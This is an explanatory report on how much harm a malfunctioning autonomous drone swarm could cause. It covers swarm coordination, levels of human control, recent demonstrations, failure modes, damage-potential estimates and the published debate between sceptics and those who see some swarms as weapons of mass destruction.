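# How much harm a malfunctioning autonomous drone swarm could do

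## What a drone swarm is, how it can malfunction and how the harm is measured

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another to pursue a shared task. Armed forces are developing swarms for scouting and attack, mainly because a swarm would let one person direct many aircraft. The designers of an armed swarm can require a person to approve every strike, or they can let the software select and attack targets without approval, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon.

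A malfunction is any behaviour that the operators did not intend. It may result from a fault, a situation that nobody foresaw, or enemy interference. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, such as when a swarm attacks civilians because its commander ordered it to.

People disagree about how much harm a malfunction could do. Some expect little, since small drones have short battery life, limited range and little ammunition. Others think the harm could be very large because a swarm has many drones that share software. Still others worry most about escalation, where one side mistakes an accident for an attack and responds, and the conflict grows in scale or intensity without any government having chosen it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a swarm is, how it can malfunction and how to measure the harm.

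### Swarms and mere crowds of drones

Journalists and officials use "swarm" loosely. DefenseScoop (2026), a news site on US defence technology, says the word can refer to several unmanned systems in use at once, but adds that it implies coordination over a shared network toward a particular military objective. The defence commentary site War on the Rocks likewise says that "a deluge is not a swarm." One practical check is to imagine shooting down a single drone. If none of the others would change what it does, the group is not a swarm.

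Most of the drones now used in war would probably fail that check. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, attributes most battlefield casualties in Ukraine to small quadcopters and describes thousands of larger Iranian drones falling on cities, airfields and oil facilities in the Middle East. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preprogrammed path. Large numbers of drones can therefore do terrible damage without coordination, so calling a group of drones a swarm does not indicate how destructive it is.

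Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses a stricter test, under which drones are more than a mass launch when nobody steers them continuously and they can identify targets on their own. This test combines coordination with target selection, which don't always occur together. Drones can coordinate closely while a person picks every target, and a lone drone can pick its own target. It is clearer to define a swarm by coordination and to treat the choice of targets as a question of human control.

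Coordination can make a swarm repeat a mistaken attack. Several existing swarms reassign a target to another drone when the first one misses it or gets shot down. If somebody put a school bus on the target list by mistake, such a swarm would attack it as persistently as it would a tank. When a human pilot steers a drone at the wrong house, the pilot next to him may well not repeat the mistake. A pre-programmed drone with wrong coordinates hits the wrong place but cannot look for another target.

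A separate article in War on the Rocks describes four ways to coordinate a swarm. In the most centralised, every drone reports to a single planner, which sends each drone its task. A hierarchy adds squad-level controllers, each directing a few drones under orders from the level above. Coordination by consensus has no planner, so the drones exchange messages and settle on a plan by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone might calculate how hard a target would be for it to reach and broadcast the figure as a bid, and the lowest bidder takes the target. Emergent coordination involves no vote. Each drone follows a few simple rules for reacting to its neighbours, much as starlings do, and the swarm's overall movement results from these reactions.

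If a central planner coordinates the swarm, its loss or error affects every drone. Distributed coordination removes this weak point, and TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, lists the lack of any single point of failure among the core principles of swarm robotics. This helps when drones drop out, but neighbours may still act on bad information from a drone that stays in the group. It is hard to know how often that happens in large physical swarms. According to *Towards applied swarm robotics*, research in the field has relied mostly on simulations or on small robots with limited sensing and computing power.

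### Three degrees of human control

The standard vocabulary for control draws heavily on *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study sorts systems by what a person can still do once the machine is running. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before continuing, so a person approves each attack by a weapon. In supervised operation, the machine continues unless a person watching it halts it. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time, often because there is no radio link. A household thermostat runs this way while the family is out.

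These categories describe how control is meant to work, but in practice a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and get a command through while the machine keeps operating. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car with a steering wheel for emergencies. The wheel is a real safeguard for an attentive driver at low speed, but it gives only the illusion of control to an inattentive driver in dense traffic at highway speed. An operator who must approve each attack may still learn of a fault only when the first wrong target is destroyed, but he can then refuse the next attack.

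A weapon's sophistication doesn't determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A land mine is very crude, but it is fully autonomous once someone has laid it. A drone with superb image recognition is semi-autonomous if it waits for a person's approval. A missile that steers itself is also semi-autonomous if a person chose the specific target, so the "autonomous strikes" that companies advertise may be only semi-autonomous.

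### What swarms do in 2026

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than twenty years ago. Crews can fire it in salvoes, with one missile going for the highest-priority target, the next for the second-highest, and so on. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest kind of swarming, but that stretches the definition, since missiles can follow such a rule without exchanging information. In 2021 the US Air Force tested four bombs designed to work together, according to Scientific American. That year the Israel Defense Forces used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to track down Hamas rocket crews in Gaza. How those drones communicated remains unclear.

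In a 2026 demonstration on a farm in Maryland, five small quadcopters running software from the American company Auterion rose over a field and formed a V. An operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a different section of it. The drones then flew to the tank by themselves and struck its side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. This unusually detailed account comes from a Bloomberg report, which the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised. Other outlets retold the same report and do not independently confirm it.

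The same report includes larger claims from Lorenz Meier, the chief executive of Auterion, who has a commercial interest because his company sells the product. According to RTVI, he says that drones with Auterion's support have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that drones with on-board computer vision have struck hundreds of times using automatic target recognition. The gap between the two figures suggests that in most of the 6,000 strikes a person chose the target and the drone only tracked it. Meier also says that a person must currently confirm any target the software proposes, though a system without this step is technically possible, according to the report.

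Some tests have also used explosives. On 8 January 2026, the US military attacked inflatable tanks with armed drones at Camp Blanding in Florida, DefenseScoop reports. One operator commanded three drones of different types over a common communication system, and they struck almost simultaneously. Auterion, which supplied the software, says they destroyed three separate targets. Other tests used more drones but, as far as the accounts show, less firepower. The defence publisher Janes reports a swarm of at least 20 in Hawaii in November 2025, and Meier told Janes that the design supports hundreds. He also claims a swarm of 22 with the US Marine Corps, according to the technology journalist Biggs. Applied Intuition UK flew eight drones in Britain on 28 April 2026. Janes says software would control such a swarm in action, while people would decide on any lethal force.

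A newer design leaves less for the human operator to do. The American firms AeroVironment and Applied Intuition demonstrated a swarm built on the Mayhem 10, a loitering munition (a single-use weapon that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack). According to the companies, as relayed by GSMinfo's *Один оператор — целый рой* ("One operator, a whole swarm"), the drones divided the tasks and reacted to new threats while a person only watched. Each drone carries about 4.5 kilograms, flies more than 100 kilometres and stays in the air for more than 50 minutes. The firms do not disclose how many drones one operator can handle. In November 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

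Ukraine is already using drone swarms in combat on a small scale. The company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with a single operator controlling one scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers engage it automatically. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software determines which drone attacks first and when. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Another system, Pasika, comes from Sine Engineering in Lviv. Its drones fly to an area on their own and circle there, communicating by radio, until they receive the order to strike targets that the operator has identified. A Ukrainian operator told The Straits Times that Pasika works very well against massed Russian assaults that come too fast for single drones.

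Russia's V2U attack drones have wings painted different colours so that they can tell each other apart by camera. For example, the red drone might take the most important target and the orange drone the next. If its camera shows that the red drone is missing, the orange drone takes over the red drone's target.

Swarms will probably get larger. A joint venture of Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Airlogix plans to supply Ukraine with thousands of drones able to use the swarming software, an Auterion representative told Janes in April 2026, but a single swarm of thousands is still a long way off. Some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of even a few tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the mesh networks over which the drones share data are hard to scale up. Drones already attack in much larger groups, though not necessarily as coordinated swarms. Russian military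 commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front on 13 March 2026, and The Straits Times suggests only that swarms may have played a role.

In most of these systems, a person still picks or confirms the target. Not all of the exceptions are swarms. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a single Swedish drone that chose its own target and bombed it, with the help of a map that people had drawn.

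### How a swarm can malfunction

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), a paper on autonomous weapons from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, separates failures from accidents. It takes its definition of failure from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, under which a system fails when it loses some of its intended function or does not perform as its designers meant it to. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. Many failures never become accidents. The paper also points out that a failed system may keep working but behave very differently, which is more worrying in a weapon than if it simply stopped.

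A drone's target-recognition software can misidentify what it sees with high confidence. Scharre describes a 2015 study of neural networks, programs that learn to sort pictures from large collections of examples. The networks identified ordinary objects about as well as people do, but when shown images that look to people like static or wavy lines, they labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Recognition software has advanced since 2015, but this kind of error still matters because a designer might try to prevent mistakes by letting a drone attack only when the software reports high confidence. That precaution fails when the software makes a high-confidence error that no operator would have thought to guard against.

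The V2U's reliance on painted wings could cause coordination to fail. If one drone loses sight of the drone ahead of it in the order, it may go out of turn, and the drones behind it follow. A moment of smoke or a sharp turn could cause this even if every motor works and the code has no errors. The result may only be that two drones hit one truck and none hits the next. Going in the wrong order could matter more in a swarm with a longer list of targets, or with orders to spare something until later.

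The best-documented example of lost navigation or communication comes from a crewed aircraft. On 1 June 2009, the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris froze in bad weather, and the autopilot disengaged and returned control to the pilots. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the fault within eleven seconds. They then misread what the aircraft was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre describes the frozen instruments as a rare but non-serious problem and says that poor displays and opaque automation contributed to the pilots' confusion.

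A drone that loses navigation or its radio link has no pilot to take over, so its programming determines whether it lands, flies home, circles or continues the attack. Militaries have a strong reason to want it to continue, because otherwise an enemy could stop the whole swarm with a jammer. The makers of the Mayhem 10 advertise that it works without satellite navigation and resists jamming. But a semi-autonomous swarm that keeps choosing targets after losing its link becomes fully autonomous when its operators know least about it.

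Software errors can stay hidden until a particular circumstance triggers them. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The Air Force nearly lost them. The date line was well known, Scharre observes, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. This was also a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units fail at the same time. The possibility of such failures is central to the argument over large swarms.

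An enemy can also make a swarm malfunction by jamming its signals, putting out decoys, feeding it false data (spoofing), breaking into its software, or studying how it behaves and exploiting that. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they could break into the software of certain cars on the road and remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes. Deception can be simpler than a break-in. For example, an enemy who worked out the V2U's colour code could in principle paint the wings of his own drones to match, though this is speculation about what the design might permit.

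These malfunctions differ in whom they harm. If a drone swarm suffered what the F-22s suffered, the drones would fall out of the sky or stop. This would endanger anyone underneath, but it would mainly hurt the army that had counted on the attack. In a recognition error, the motors, guidance and fuses all work, but the drones attack the wrong thing. The Pentagon calls the result an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The term covers civilian deaths and fratricide, which is an attack by a force on its own side or its allies. It can also cover an attack on a legitimate target at the wrong time, such as when a drone destroys an enemy radar during a crisis before any government has decided to fight.

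Some failures fall between the two categories, such as a weapon that attacks nobody but ignores every command. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer responds to its owner. Troops would have to keep out of the area. The same fault can also fall into either category, depending on a design decision made years earlier. When a swarm loses its communications link, it lands if that is its default, but nobody can call it off if its default is to continue.

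### Damage potential

Scharre compares weapons by their damage potential, which is the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. Risk, as he defines it, also depends on how likely the failure is. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person does and still have the higher damage potential, because nobody interrupts the mistakes it does make.

Damage potential depends first on what he calls inherent hazard: the weapon's armament, what it attacks and where. A system with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also depends on the time between the start of the failure and its correction. How much damage the weapon can do in that time depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.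 A bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance and intercontinental range could do far more damage than a small quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

A further step, which is the important one for swarms, is to add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type in operation at one time. Scharre asks militaries to do this because identical weapons usually have identical software, so a flaw in one probably exists in all. Ten thousand pistol-armed quadcopters would therefore count as a serious hazard, even though one alone is minor. The full total is at stake only if the drones would fail together, which the calculation assumes but cannot show.

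His main illustration compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting software, and that a flaw in the software makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person approves | Time in the air | Wrong targets per failing weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Each launch, at a specific radar | About 4.5 minutes | One at most, within a narrow field of view |
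| Harpy, a loitering munition | Each launch, over a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One at most, anywhere in that area |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Each strike | Long, over a wide area | One missile astray, then the operator can refuse the next |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The mission | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The HARM is the most constrained. A crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar, and the flaw matters only if a wrong object is in the missile's view during the short time its sensor is active. If one missile goes astray, the crew stops firing.

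Even with the same warhead, the Harpy is more dangerous. It stays up more than thirty times as long and searches for targets, so it is much more likely to come across something that its flawed software misidentifies as a radar. The person launching it can judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the region is acceptable, but he knows too little to judge an attack on a particular radar next to an apartment block. After a mistake, he can decline to launch more Harpies, but he may be unable to recall those already flying.

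Requiring human approval for attacks limits the damage a drone can do. The semi-autonomous drone can roam like a Harpy, but its damage potential is closer to that of a HARM because it sends target data back and waits for approval. Without this step, the same aircraft could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles. Scharre adds that because a drone can return home, a government might send one to patrol during a tense period before any fighting, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force. A fully autonomous drone on patrol could end up using force without a human having decided to.

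A swarm's place in the table depends on whether a person picks each target. If so, as in Maryland, a swarm of single-use drones resembles a salvo of HARMs. If the drones search for targets themselves, it resembles a salvo of Harpies. It is worse in that an operator can launch Harpies one at a time and see how the early ones behave before sending the rest, which is impossible when launching five hundred drones at once.

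### A worked example

A simple formula, created for this report and not taken from Scharre, illustrates how these factors interact. The inputs are invented.

harm = min(N × m, r × t) × q × c

A swarm of N drones carrying m munitions each can fire at most N × m munitions. If it makes r attacks a minute and someone halts it after t minutes, it has time for r × t attacks. The number of attacks is the smaller of N × m and r × t. A share q of these attacks hits a wrong target, and each wrong hit causes c casualties on average.

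Suppose 500 single-use drones make 20 attacks a minute, 40% of the attacks are on wrong targets (q = 0.4), and each of those causes 1.5 casualties on average (c = 1.5). If the operators halt the swarm after 5 minutes, it has made 100 attacks, 40 of them on wrong targets, and caused 60 casualties. If nobody halts it, all 500 drones attack, 200 of them on wrong targets, and cause 300 casualties. Each minute of delay adds 12 casualties until the swarm runs out of drones after 25 minutes.

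If the swarm attacks ten times as fast, at 200 attacks a minute, it uses every drone in two and a half minutes. A halt at 5 minutes is then too late to save anyone, and there are 300 casualties with or without it. This case may be more realistic than the slower one, since the selling point of the Florida demonstration was that the drones struck almost simultaneously. More ammunition, by contrast, makes a halt more useful. If each of the 500 drones carries four munitions and the swarm attacks at the slower pace, a failure that isn't halted causes 1,200 casualties, while a halt at 5 minutes still limits the number to 60.

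The harm also depends on the size of the swarm. On the same assumptions, a group of 25 single-use drones, as many as Swarmer says it has tested, would cause 15 casualties if nothing halted it. A swarm of 500 drones would be considerably larger than any described above, though not much larger than the group of drones that Russian commentators reported in March.

The least certain number is q. Setting it at 0.4 gives an average that may never occur. If each drone errs independently, the results will cluster around 300 casualties. If all the drones share one flaw, the swarm may make no errors on most days, but on a bad day every hit may be wrong, which puts q at 1 and casualties at 750. That figure is also a ceiling of sorts. A failure is bounded, meaning that its worst possible harm has a known upper limit, when the maker can vouch for the number of drones, their ammunition and the harm a single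 hit can do. The number of drones and munitions is easy to vouch for. Casualties per hit are harder, because a warhead that injures one soldier in a trench can injure a dozen people at a bus stop. Range therefore matters even though the formula has no separate term for it, since a swarm confined to the battlefield cannot reach civilian places like the bus stop. The formula counts only people the drones hit, so it leaves out anyone who dies because a government mistook the malfunction for a deliberate attack.

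## The view that a malfunction would stay small

People who expect a malfunction to do little harm point to the limits of the hardware. In the formula above, casualties cannot exceed the number of munitions times the casualties each one causes, and both numbers are low for small drones. A small drone has minutes of battery life and usually carries one explosive charge, which destroys the drone along with the target. A failing swarm will therefore stop fairly soon, even if nobody notices the fault or can call the swarm off.

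The grenade that consumer quadcopters most often drop in the Ukraine war weighs 350 grams and has a claimed effective radius of six metres, according to *Moving Targets* (Hambling, 2025), a survey of the war's drones in a counterterrorism journal. A grenade this small frequently fails to incapacitate its target, so crews have to drop several.

A swarm also cannot replace what it has used. People have to charge the batteries, load the munitions and launch the drones, and they can refuse once they know that something is wrong. In *Robots Kill*, an interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, Scharre says that robots which build and launch other robots are not coming any time soon. A swarm that escapes control can therefore only get smaller, unlike a virus that escapes from a laboratory, which can infect more people each week.

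### Scharre against Russell

The best-known dispute about these limits began with *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film about deliberate attacks in which palm-sized drones recognise people by their faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The dispute is also relevant to malfunctions, because a wall or a net stops a drone equally well whether the attack is deliberate or accidental. Someone planning a massacre could also choose a time and place where the drones would kill many people, while a malfunction would happen there only by chance. So if physical limits keep a deliberate attack small, they should also limit the harm from a malfunction of the same drones. But even if a planned attack could kill a great many people, a malfunction might not kill as many.

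Scharre replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. His opening, which CNAS (2017) reprints, calls the film "very much science fiction," though he accepted that the technology exists. According to the excerpts in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Russell, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and two other co-authors answered in the same magazine a month later. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces long excerpts from their answer.

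They pointed out that the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, was already in mass production. It still needed a radio link, but a Pentagon programme aimed to let drones hunt in packs with only occasional contact. They also cited a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones. The Perdix carried no weapons, and the co-authors found it hard to see why anyone would need so many just for reconnaissance. That inference is weak, since unarmed drones could also serve as decoys or jammers.

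Russell's side has nevertheless been right about the number of drones. Hambling reports that Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025 alone. These are racing quadcopters that carry a warhead and are steered by a pilot wearing video goggles. Scharre has so far been right about their purpose, since the two armies buy them mainly to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers. But if recognition software fails, that purpose gives little protection, and the harm still depends on how many drones there are.

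Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the film's drones. He told Breaking Defense that small drones are also vulnerable to jamming, high-powered microwaves and other drones. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones through, and Scharre's answer was several layers of defence. Russell and his co-authors responded with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to stop the bombers, but they wrote that after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, calls defence against small drones a hard research problem.

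Ukraine has done far better than Britain did in the Blitz. At one point it was intercepting more than 90% of Russia's Shaheds, the large Iranian-designed attack drones, according to Hambling, though the share fell as Russia sent more at a time. Small drones are harder to shoot. The most effective defence against them is jamming, which reportedly brings down over half of all FPV drones. Many of these are brought down by their own side's jammers, which suggests that jamming would also work on an army's own failing swarm. But jamming works only on drones that depend on a radio or satellite signal, so it is least useful against a fully autonomous swarm, whose drones make all their decisions on board.

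The war has also tested netting, which is similar to chicken wire. It now covers miles of road near the front, where it catches drones or sets off their bombs early. But FPV drones can slip through small gaps, and one drone can tear a hole for the next. Commanders also put defences where they expect the enemy. Most towns have no nets over their streets, and a stray swarm may reach one of them.

The rest of the exchange concerned terrorists. Russell and his co-authors thought that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State could have bought millions of them with its estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion. A low price matters a great deal for deliberate misuse but very little for a malfunction, where an army has already bought and launched the drones.

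### The sceptic's figures, then and now

Aguirre argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. A sceptical commenter replied that year with a more detailed case that the harm would be small, working out what one or a few shipping containers full of drones could do to a city.

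The commenter first said that drones costing $100 had a range of around 100 metres, and that the longest-range consumer models, at several hundred to several thousand dollars, managed 1 to 8 kilometres. Designers could not optimise for range alone, because an armed drone also has to carry a charge and a computer. At a guessed speed of 20 km/h, the drones would need half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres, though by the commenter's own figures they would run out of power first. If they attacked immediately, the noise would warn everyone further out, and if they waited until they had spread out, people would notice so many drones in the sky. Several launch points would shorten the distances but complicate the timing.

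The commenter added that even at rush hour, few people are out in the open. Most are in buildings, cars or public transport, and they would only have to stay there until the drones ran out of energy. The event would be over "in minutes, probably." A population that expected such attacks could protect itself further with light coverings over the pavements, and even with umbrellas and cricket bats.

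The table compares these figures with newer ones. The 15-minute figure comes from Choussat's *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (2026), and the other new figures come from Hambling.

| | Sceptic, 2020 | Newer figures, 2025–26 | Does the old figure hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 m for $100 drones; 1 to 8 km for consumer models | About 20 km for an FPV drone costing under $500; more than 30 km for a consumer quadcopter costing under $2,500 | No, except perhaps for the very cheapest |
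| Speed | 20 km/h | Up to 87 km/h for the same quadcopter; over 160 km/h for racing drones | Only in tight spaces |
| Time in the air | Minutes | About 15 minutes for an armed FPV drone; up to 51 minutes for the quadcopter without a payload | Yes |

The war provides no evidence for or against the 100-metre figure, because armies don't use $100 toy drones in combat. But for several hundred dollars they can now buy drones with a range of 20 kilometres. Such a drone can reach any point in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, more than six times the area within a range of 8 kilometres. People would also have less warning. A drone that covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes flies at 80 km/h, so it would reach the edge of the sceptic's 10-kilometre circle in seven and a half minutes instead of thirty.

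The limit on flight time has held up better. Small armed drones that stay in the air would still exhaust their batteries within an hour. Choussat answers that a drone could land and wait, using very little power, and might remain dangerous for days or weeks. A malfunctioning swarm could do this only if its designers had given it the ability. But an army might well want that ability, for instance to close a road, and the danger from a malfunction could then last as long as a minefield. Existing drones can also leave danger behind. According to Hambling, a single consumer quadcopter can lay up to eight anti-personnel mines.

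How much shelter helps depends on what the drones carry. A car protects its passengers fairly well against a palm-sized drone with a tiny charge, but does little against an FPV drone, which typically carries a two-kilogram payload, often an anti-tank warhead. A swarm that mistakes buses for troop carriers would also target the vehicles in which people are sheltering. Some FPV drones carry warheads that can level a building, and FPV drones that trail a fibre-optic cable already fly into garages and hangars to look for vehicles.

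Shelter also prevents fewer deaths from a small swarm than it would if the drones struck at random, because they search for targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of a town's 40,000 people are outdoors when a swarm starts attacking people there. A swarm of 100 drones would run out of charges long before it ran out of targets, so having the other 38,000 people indoors would not reduce the death toll. If the swarm had 10,000 drones, the limit would be the number of people outdoors, which would fall as the alarm spread. For swarms of the size that exist today, the limit is ammunition.

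Aguirre called the commenter's analysis highly speculative. He wrote that the commenter had assumed attack drones would improve little and governments would be able and willing to defend every soft target, and that even then the countermeasures would be costly. The commenter replied that defences would improve along with the drones, and doubted that the drones would be very destructive even if nobody prepared. The war has shown that Aguirre was right about range and speed. The larger disagreement remains unsettled because no army is known to have released a large autonomous swarm over a city.

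Another of the commenter's arguments is weaker now than when it was made. The commenter said that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were neither easy to build nor useful. Even then, Aguirre pointed to Turkey's Kargu drones. Hambling now lists a Ukrainian maker, Saker, whose systems can find, select and attack targets without human intervention.

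### Faults that disable and faults that kill

Another argument for this view is that most faults make a weapon useless rather than dangerous. To kill anyone, a drone has to take off, stay in the air, reach the right area, pick out a target, hit it and detonate. A dead battery, a broken motor or a bad fuse ends the attack. The exceptions are mostly the errors in navigation and recognition described earlier.

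The closest thing to evidence for this view is wartime losses. Choussat says that 75% of the drones made today never reach their targets and that jamming makes drones fly harmlessly off course. He attributes the losses to enemy defences, so although they fit the argument, they are a poor guide to how often faults are harmless. A drone that goes off course over empty fields may do no harm, but it still carries two kilograms of explosive if it comes down in a town.

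Choussat also gives a reason to worry about the remaining faults, arguing that killing indiscriminately takes much less skill than fighting a battle, where a drone has to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy and find the weak points of an armoured vehicle. If he is right, the ability to tell targets apart is one of the hardest to build and may be one of the first to fail. A drone that could no longer tell a soldier from a farmer, but could still fly and detect human shapes, would keep nearly all of its ability to kill.

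If most faults would ground the swarm, a harmful malfunction is less likely, but the worst case is just as bad. Even if 99 faults out of 100 grounded the swarm, the other one could cause it to use all its munitions.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons go further and suggest that these weapons may make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They argue that no army wants a weapon that attacks its own troops, so armies will wait for one that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy uniforms, and that such a weapon should also be able to tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. This is a reasonable argument for wars between uniformed armies, but many of the people an army fights may wear no uniform. An army can also protect its own troops with radio beacons that civilians don't carry, so it may not need to wait for a weapon that can recognize uniforms.

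The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, is a small real-world case in favour of this view. It has killed two people in accidents. Attacks and collisions killed 71 of the roughly 1,000 crew on four American ships that carried it. If those ships had needed 36 more sailors to work guns by hand, then at the same death rate two or three of those sailors would have died. But the numbers are too small to prove anything, and shooting at incoming missiles over open water is much easier than using a drone to look for soldiers in a village.

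The commenter under Aguirre's post made a similar estimate for war as a whole. State-based conflicts were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over three decades. Nobody knows whether a quarter is realistic. Even if it is, a disaster during those decades could still kill many people in a single day. The commenter also came to accept that the risk of escalation to nuclear war matters much more than some of these direct effects.

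### Where the limits stop working

The argument that a malfunction would do little harm is strongest for the swarms now in combat. Swarmer's team of three drones carries so few munitions that even a complete failure would kill few people in most places.

The limits on energy and ammunition apply to each drone, so the possible harm rises with the number launched together, but the total payload of a swarm of small drones can still be modest. The largest Ukrainian attacks that Russian commentators described in March involved about 400 drones. If each carried two kilograms, the whole attack would have carried 800 kilograms, less than a single 2,000-pound bomb. This comparison somewhat understates the danger, since 400 charges that hit separate targets can kill more people than one bomb in one place.

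Bigger drones could do much more harm. A Shahed typically carries a 45-kilogram warhead, and some have flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Four hundred of them would carry about 18 tonnes, roughly the load of the intercontinental bomber that Scharre uses as his example of a very hazardous weapon. Shaheds generally fly to set locations and don't search for targets as a group, so they are not yet a swarm in the sense used here. The Mayhem 10, described earlier, comes closer, and it could reach any point in an area about the size of Belgium, so limited range might not keep a swarm of them on the battlefield.

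Short range also does little to limit harm when the launch point is close to people. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to carry dozens of small drones close to Russian airbases and launched them there, so they had only a short distance to fly. An army that launches a swarm inside a city puts its drones just as close to civilians.

Ammunition limits the harm less when drones are reusable, although people still have to reload them. If the crew can see that a drone bombed the wrong house, they will presumably ground it. But if it strikes out of sight and wrongly reports hitting an enemy position, they may reload it, and the harm could keep growing with each flight for much longer than a battery charge lasts.

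The size of a drone's explosive charge matters less when the target can burn or crash. Hambling notes that a few kilograms of explosive set four-engined aircraft ablaze in the June attack, and Ukrainian drones have repeatedly set fire to Russian oil refineries. A collision between an airliner and even an unarmed drone could be catastrophic. A few small drones that strayed near a busy airport could therefore kill more people than a much larger swarm that attacked the wrong trench.

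## The view that a malfunction could kill thousands or more

Batteries and small warheads limit the harm one drone can do, but an army can launch many drones. Some researchers therefore think that certain swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These researchers mainly consider deliberate attacks, so their estimates are at best a rough upper limit on the harm a malfunction could do.

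### Why some swarms might be weapons of mass destruction

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a monograph for a US Air Force research centre. He applies it only to swarms that carry weapons, move by themselves and choose their own targets. The US government alone has used 20 definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so he asks why people treat these weapons as a separate class. His answer is that these weapons can kill very large numbers of people, their users cannot aim them to spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. Kallenborn thinks armed autonomous swarms are comparable in scale and in the danger to civilians, but he accepts that they kill by ordinary means, with bullets and explosives.

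He argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties if it has enough drones. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he gives the example of Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. If all 2,018 had carried bombs, he writes, they could certainly have caused mass casualties. If half of them had each killed one person, about 1,000 people would have died.

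The example shows that thousands of drones can fly at once, but not that they can find targets together. In the monograph, Kallenborn himself notes that the thousand or so drones at the 2018 Olympics followed preprogrammed paths and did not communicate with one another. He considers the need to share information among so many drones the main limit on a swarm's size.

In Aguirre's view, a weapon of mass destruction is one that a single person can use to kill many others with very little support. Rifles don't qualify, because although 10,000 of them can kill a great many people, they need 10,000 people to fire them. Today's drones don't fit the definition well either. Each drone can require up to six people, so a swarm of 10,000 could require as many as 60,000. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but someone still has to charge and load the drones.

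Kallenborn also claims that these swarms cannot spare civilians. This claim depends on what a drone can learn from its sensors. The software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then work out whether the person holding the rifle is a soldier or a farmer. It would also have to recognise when a soldier is too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Mobility adds to the danger because a moving weapon can reach more civilians. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select its own targets on the border with the North, but it stays where the army put it, and few civilians go there. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on Antarctic sea ice, where it would threaten hardly anyone unless it had wheels and could move into a research station.

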